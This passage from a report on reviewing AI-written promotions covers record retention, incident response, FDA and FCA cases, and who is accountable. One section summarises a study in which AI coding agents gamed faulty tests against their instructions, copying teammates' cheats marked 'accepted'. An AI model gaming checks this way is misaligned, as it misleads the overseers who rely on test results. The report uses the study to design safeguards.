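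US drug companies can borrow more exact requirements from 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records and signatures. A signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can transfer the signature to another record. It must also keep a time-stamped audit trail in which later changes don't obscure earlier entries.

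Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, so it probably doesn't cover the approval records of a review committee that exists only by company policy. Its requirements are still worth copying. Stating what each signature means is especially useful on a committee, because a doctor who signs to confirm the trial figures may not have looked at the layout. Linking the signature to the record serves the same purpose as tying an approval to a fingerprint.

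### How much to log

Firms complain most about the cost of storage, and estimates of it differ widely. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* gives the SEC's estimate that an average brokerage firm spends about $5,000 a year storing the documents Rule 17a-4 requires, or $16.5 million for the whole industry. But in SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter from a trade group for securities firms, the firm with the highest costs reported about $37 million a year by itself.

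SIFMA's survey was small and informal, and the group is campaigning for lighter rules. Its figures also include messages that firms aren't required to keep, since 44% of the firms had never permanently deleted them. Even so, the SEC's figure looks far too low for large firms, some of which keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday.

Approval records cost little to store. If each record takes 20 megabytes, mostly for images, 10,000 of them take 200 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. A specialised archive costs more, but storage is still a weak argument against keeping full approval records. Finding and reading the right records during an investigation costs more than storing them, and clearly labelled fields reduce that cost.

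Privacy is a better reason to limit what a firm records. A chatbot's log may contain details of a customer's debts or illness, and employers can use the times in an approval record to monitor employees. European data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. FINRA also warns that AI agents may unintentionally store or disclose sensitive data. A firm can reduce the risk by putting a customer number in the approval record and keeping the customer's details in a separate file with its own fingerprint. It can then delete the details when legally required, without invalidating the main record's fingerprint.

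Complete records can also hurt a firm in court. If an approver writes "the warning looks small, but the campaign starts at noon", the firm may have to hand that note to a regulator or to a customer's lawyer. Recording only a name and a date, as some firms will be tempted to do, would remove the damaging note but also the evidence that other approvers did their work carefully. A better response to such a note is to hold the advertisement.

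Firms have also paid heavily for keeping too few records. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* counts more than 90 SEC settlements over record-keeping, with over $2.2 billion in penalties. SIFMA calls the violations technical and says they involved no misconduct that harmed investors. Many of the settlements concerned business messages on employees' personal phones, so they don't show what a missing prompt log would cost.

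On balance, a firm should keep the full record for everything it publishes, including the prompts, for as long as it must keep the item itself. It can keep less for work it never published. For a rejected draft, the text, the verdict and the reason are usually enough. The firm can delete detailed reading times after a few months, once it has used them to check how its approvers work. Before deleting anything, the firm needs a lawyer to confirm that no retention rule covers it and that it is unlikely to be needed in an investigation or lawsuit.

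These retention choices should be easy to change. Rule 17a-4 is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?*. SIFMA wants the SEC to exempt AI-generated transcripts and protect firms that follow reasonable procedures. If the software sets a separate retention period for each field, a firm can shorten one period and still keep the rest of the record.

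## Finding the cause and who is responsible when a bad claim was approved

Suppose a customer sends the fund company a screenshot of the advertisement on its website, which reads "The fund has paid 6% every year and your capital is protected." The company finds a principal's approval on file. It now has to limit the harm and find out how the sentence got there. Limiting the harm comes first, because people may be investing because of that page while staff investigate.

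### The first response

1. Withdraw the piece and every variant of it, including translations, queued emails and copies on partners' websites. Someone should save the live page first, or the customer's screenshot may be the only proof of what the public saw.
2. Find out who saw it. The email system has an exact list of recipients. A website's logs usually give only a number of visits, but the company can identify customers who bought the fund while the page was up.
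3. Correct the claim for those people.
4. Notify the regulator where the rules require it.
5. Preserve the record. The company should suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs, prompts and settings before anyone repairs them.
6. Search for the same claim elsewhere, and take anything that turns up back to step 1.

The FDA gave fairly exact instructions for step 3 in *ImmunityBio, Inc* (2026), a warning letter about promotions for a cancer drug. It asked for a correction that would reach the same audience as the original, in the same media where possible, and generally run for as long and as often. The correction should describe the original promotion, put each point right and contain no promotional claims.

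The fund company's version might read: "From November 16 to 20, this page stated that the fund had paid 6% every year and that your capital was protected. Both statements were wrong. The fund paid 6% in three of the last five years, 3% in one and nothing in the other, and you may lose money." The correction should go through the approval gate too, because a content agent asked to write it could easily add a line about the fund's strengths. The company may owe customers who bought the fund that week more than a notice, so its lawyers should consider whether to offer to reverse those purchases.

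Whether the company must notify a regulator depends on how serious the violation is. FINRA Rule 4530 requires a brokerage firm to report a serious violation within 30 calendar days after it has concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that one occurred. Serious violations include conduct with a widespread impact and material failures of the firm's systems that affect many customers. In Britain, a firm must tell the FCA immediately about a significant breach of its rules. A single flawed web page might fall below both thresholds, but the same false promise approved forty times by a reviewer agent probably wouldn't. The company may not know whether it has to notify anyone until it has searched for other copies of the claim.

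Fixing an AI system can easily destroy the evidence of what went wrong. An engineer who sees the false sentence will want to change the content agent's instructions at once. If nobody has saved the old instructions, the company can't find out later whether they caused the problem. Some AI providers also delete their logs after about a month.

A search for the claim's exact words will miss paraphrases such as "dependable income, year after year". It is better to list every live item that relies on the same source, then have the reviewer agent check whether a reader of each would conclude that the fund pays the same amount every year. The search should also cover the approved-claims library, the templates and the chatbot's instructions.

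### When a company repeats the claim

The warning letter to ImmunityBio was the third in about six months about its bladder cancer drug, Anktiva. In September 2025 the FDA objected to a webpage for health professionals from Altor BioScience, an ImmunityBio subsidiary. The page stated that 84% of patients who responded to treatment had avoided bladder removal for 36 months, and that disease-specific survival was 99%. The FDA said the trial had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the patients would have done as well without the drug. It didn't dispute the figures themselves. It asked Altor to stop making such claims and to list every promotion that contained similar ones.

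Four months later, the FDA found the two figures still on that page and also on a page for patients. Both pages had a footnote advising readers to interpret the results with caution. The agency said the footnote didn't make the pages any less misleading, because the trial could not support the claims.

The third letter, in March 2026, concerned a television advertisement and a podcast. On the podcast, ImmunityBio's executive chairman said that Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers". The FDA had approved it for one type of bladder cancer, and only in combination with another treatment. The agency cited both earlier letters and objected that the company was still promoting the drug in a similarly misleading way.

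The FDA had addressed the first two letters to Altor's senior vice president for regulatory affairs. It addressed the third to ImmunityBio's chief executive, asked for a corrective communication for the first time, and warned of possible seizure and injunction. According to Fierce Pharma's *ImmunityBio hit with FDA warning letter over Anktiva promotions* (2026), the third letter was the year's first full warning letter from the FDA's drug promotion office, which had otherwise sent milder untitled letters. Bloomberg Law's *ImmunityBio, Soon-Shiong Sued by Investor Over FDA Admonition* (2026) reports that an investor filed a proposed class action less than two weeks after the letter's date.

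In April, ImmunityBio (2026) announced that it had removed the podcast from its website and asked other sites to do the same. It also promised to train executives, expand its promotional review committee's procedures, and have outside lawyers audit future high-visibility communications. It has since added a website banner linking to a corrective communication. In October, the FDA (2026) approved Anktiva for a wider group of bladder cancer patients, but this doesn't make the claim about "all cancers" true.

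The company also stated that the television advertisement had never aired, but it had submitted it to the FDA on the form that drug companies file when they first use a promotion. A reliable record of when each item was first and last used would prevent this kind of confusion and show whether there is an audience that needs a correction.

The FDA's letters don't mention AI, and searching for the claims would have helped with only some of the material. After the first letter, a search for the two percentages should have found them on the page for health professionals, and on the patients' page if it was already up. No search would have prevented the podcast, where the executive chairman was speaking. The chief executive also appeared in the television advertisement, so an employee who rejected it would have had to overrule the company's two top executives.

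### Mistakes that agents copy from one another

If content agents can read one another's work, a wrongly approved claim may spread before anyone notices it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar problem among AI agents that write software. The agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to give up and explain why if they couldn't complete the task properly.

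When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file that listed their teammates' code with a label for each entry. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Withdrawing the acceptance helped only partly. After Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings worked better before an acceptance than after it. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

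Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat later. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

These results suggest that the fund company should delete the false sentence from every library, folder and memory that content agents can read, not just mark it "withdrawn" in the approved-claims library. The company should keep the archived copy where agents can't open it, and start new sessions for any agents that have worked with the sentence. Vaid didn't test whether removing a cheat from the shared file stops it from spreading, so the company still has to check new drafts for the claim.

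All the tasks in the study were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study doesn't show that 94% of content agents would repeat a wrongly approved claim. A content agent also has less reason to cheat, because an honest advertisement can pass an approval gate, while honest code could never pass the faulty test. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

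The problem could be worse in advertising. Vaid's agents had instructions that ruled out the cheat, but a content agent that finds "your capital is protected" in the library may have no reason to think anything is wrong.

### Tracing the advertisement backwards

Once the page is down, the company can work out how the sentence got published. Working backwards from publication to writing is quickest, because comparing two fingerprints takes seconds and shows whether the principal approved this version.

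| Stage | What to open | What it might reveal | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Fingerprints of the live page and the approved version, and the log of edits | The fingerprints differ | Late edit |
| Human decision | The agent's verdict as the approver saw it, and the approver's reason | The agent had flagged the payment history, and the approver released the page anyway | Ignored warning |
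| Agent's verdict | The list of requirements the agent received with this draft | No requirement about the word "protected" | Missed rule |
| Evidence | The saved sources, and the log of files opened | An old brochure in place of the payment history | Bad source |
| Writing | The prompts and the earlier versions | Marketing asked the agent to "stress how dependable the fund is" | Where the claim began |

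Suppose the published page's fingerprint matches the approved version's, so nobody changed the page after approval. The reviewer agent had passed the draft, which means the principal didn't ignore a warning. The company then checks which requirements the software sent to the agent. The rulebook has one about the word "protected", but the software shortlists requirements for each draft and had left that one out, which explains why the agent passed the second half of the sentence.

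The first half has a different cause. The payment history had failed to open, and the content agent took "6% every year" from a brochure printed after three good years. The brochure went into the evidence file, and both the reviewer agent and the principal found that the draft matched it. The principal could have noticed that a brochure is a poor source for a payment record, but the screen labelled it only "Source 1".

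This investigation finds a bad source, a missed rule and a badly designed screen, and the company should fix all three. If the investigators had stopped at the first plausible explanation, they would probably have blamed the principal, whose name is on the approval.

If the principal ignored a warning, the company should also find out why. The reviewer agent might have escalated the page with a note that the fund paid 6% in only three years, and the principal might have released it anyway. Before calling this carelessness, the company should check how many of the other warnings the principal received that day were false alarms. If 35 out of 40 were, a new principal would soon start ignoring them too, so the remedy is to make the agent more accurate.

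If the reviewer agent had the right rule and the right records but still passed the draft, the company can run the saved draft through the same version of the agent 20 times. If the draft passes three times, the agent can recognise the fault but sometimes misses it, and the gate could require several passes in a row. If the draft passes all 20 times, the agent consistently misses the fault, and other drafts with the same fault have probably been published. A rerun is much less informative if the provider has since changed the model.

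The cause also determines which other approvals the company should reopen. If the cause was a late edit, the company should check everything else the same account changed. If a rule was missing from the shortlist, it should recheck every relevant draft since the rule dropped out. A bad source casts doubt on every approval that relied on it, and an ignored warning casts doubt on the other escalated items that the same person released.

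### The Purolea case

A fault is harder to trace when it is something an AI system left out. This was part of the problem at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drug products in Michigan. FDA investigators inspected its plant in October 2025, and the company told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, in order to comply with FDA requirements.

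The investigators found that Purolea had distributed its products without first collecting evidence that its manufacturing process reliably yields products of the right quality, a step called process validation. According to the FDA's letter to the company, when the investigators pointed this out, Purolea replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required".

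The FDA sent that letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on April 2. It cites 21 CFR 211.22(c), a rule from the 1970s that doesn't mention AI. The rule makes a drug manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The FDA reasoned that a company may use AI to help write such documents but must then review them for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules, which Purolea hadn't done. The agency treated the missing review as a violation in itself and didn't identify an error in any particular AI-written document.

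Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes production and uses AI for this work, the FDA requires that any output or recommendation from an AI agent be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. This requirement covers advice as well as documents, so it would apply to an AI agent's answer about which rules the company has to follow.

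However, a reviewer reading the documents could have confirmed that every specification was accurate and still not noticed that process validation was missing, unless they already knew that the law required it. A quality unit therefore needs a list of requirements that comes from the regulations or a qualified adviser. Similarly, if the agent that writes an ad also supplies the list of required warnings, the reviewer will find every listed warning in the ad but miss any that the agent omitted from the list.

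The case is a limited guide to advertising because section 211.22(c) covers manufacturing, and no similar rule requires a person at a drug company to approve an advertisement. The brokerage rule on principals is closer to section 211.22(c), since it also reserves the decision for a qualified person.

AI was only one of Purolea's problems. The investigators saw insects and filth in the plant. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates without checking them, and sold unapproved drugs labelled for shingles and genital herpes. It might well have received a warning letter without using AI. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* calls the letter the first relating to AI, but a lawyer quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, cautions that it doesn't mean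 the FDA opposes AI.

### Who answers to whom

Several parties may have to answer for the fund advertisement, to different people and for different things.

| Who | Answers to | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Regulators and customers | Every claim it publishes |
| The human approver | The firm, and in US brokerage also FINRA | Whether the review was reasonable |
| The senior manager in charge | The firm's board, and in Britain also the FCA | The choice of tools, the testing, the staffing and the workload |
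| The AI supplier | The firm, under their contract | Whatever the contract promises |

The firm can't pass its responsibility to the software. Air Canada tried to in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and the airline refused the passenger's claim.

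Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A correct payment table elsewhere on the fund company's website would probably be an equally weak defence.

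The decision doesn't bind other courts or make firms liable for every chatbot mistake. The passenger won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that can produce its test results, audits and a full approval record would have a better argument that it took reasonable care. A regulator can still act against a misleading advertisement even if no customer could win damages.

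Britain's FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls they need. Its position on responsibility also applies to advertisements, though the statement offers little detail on them because much of it concerns agents that handle consumers' money.

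Under Britain's regime for senior managers, a named person is accountable for each area of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to run it properly. PA Consulting points out that the regime has never required managers to carry out every activity themselves. The manager responsible for marketing at the fund company wouldn't have to read each advertisement, but would have to explain why the firm chose its reviewer agent, how it tested the agent, and what they did when they learned that approvals were taking 20 seconds.

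The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, examined how AI will change retail financial services. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises its main message as a shift from AI in the back office to more autonomous AI in the delivery of regulated services. It says financial promotions and accountability are among the issues that need careful analysis. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime for senior managers will stay as it is, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

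Managers have good reason to want that clarification. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), from a company that sells AI to financial firms, quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. In January, a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers must have about AI that could cause such harm. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, in *AI in financial services* (2026), but Rundle complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Until the FCA is more specific, a manager's safest course is probably to keep dated evidence of each decision about the gate and the reasons for it.

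In US brokerage, FINRA can fine, suspend or bar an individual principal as well as penalise the firm. A mistaken approval isn't automatically misconduct, because FINRA's supervision rule requires only reasonable supervision. Regulatory Notice 22-10, published in 2022, explains how FINRA decides whether to charge a chief compliance officer with failure to supervise. FINRA considers whether the firm had given the officer supervisory duties and whether the officer carried them out reasonably. Factors that weigh against a charge include too little staff or budget and an excessive workload. The notice covers compliance officers, but the same reasoning would seem fair for a principal who has 60 advertisements to approve in an afternoon.

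The AI supplier is usually liable only to the firm, and software contracts commonly cap that liability at around a year's fees. If the fund company pays $60,000 a year for its reviewer agent, and the false promise costs it $400,000 in refunds and legal fees, the company would bear at least $340,000 itself. It may gain more from contract terms that require the supplier to keep logs, announce model changes and help with investigations.

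A supplier can also be regulated directly if it does more than provide a tool. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's warning that a business can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Albu lists financial promotions among the activities that may require authorisation. A supplier is unlikely to need it just because its model helps the fund company's staff write drafts, but may well need it if the supplier's own agent sends British consumers invitations to invest.

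### Blame and the nearest human

A firm that names an approver for every item also creates someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it.

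One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made the operators think it was closed. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the design of the control room had misled them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

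The principal in the investigation above was in a similar position to the operators. The screen showed a passing verdict and a matching source, with no sign that the payment history had failed to open. Dismissing the principal would satisfy people who want someone to blame, but the brochure would still be in the evidence file and the rule would still be missing from the shortlist.

Still, there is a good case for a named approver. Elish's pilots had only minutes to understand an emergency, whereas a principal can wait until the next day to decide on a doubtful advertisement. A named person has clear authority to refuse, which a committee or a shared login lacks. They can also explain later what they saw and why they approved it. Without a named approver, a firm can end up like Purolea, whose only explanation for a missing safeguard was that the AI hadn't mentioned it.

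The disagreement is mostly about how much control the approver has. Approvers should answer for what they could reasonably have found with the time, evidence and authority they had. If a principal spent 15 minutes on the advertisement, saw a warning that the fund had paid 6% in only three years and still released the advertisement, the principal is largely to blame. If the principal had only five minutes and the brochure, the manager who set the workload and accepted the tool is mostly responsible. The firm should write down this division of responsibility before an incident, because the manager may be the one who assigns blame afterward.

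The "reviewer of record" that ICFDT proposes for machine-generated communications should be someone who can change how the firm tests and uses the tool. If the firm names a junior employee who only runs the validation software, the record won't identify the person who could have prevented the mistake.

A firm can test whether an approver's mistake was unusual by planting the same draft, with the same evidence and the same verdict from the agent, in the normal workload of five other qualified approvers. As with any planted item, the publishing system must stop the draft from being published. If approvers normally caught 90% of faults like this one, at least four of the five would miss it in fewer than one in 2,000 such tests. If they normally caught 30%, at least four would miss it in about half the tests. So if four or more miss it, replacing the original approver is unlikely to help, and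 the firm should change what approvers see or how much they have to read. If all five catch it, the firm has better grounds for asking what went wrong with the original review, though the original approver may have had a much busier day.
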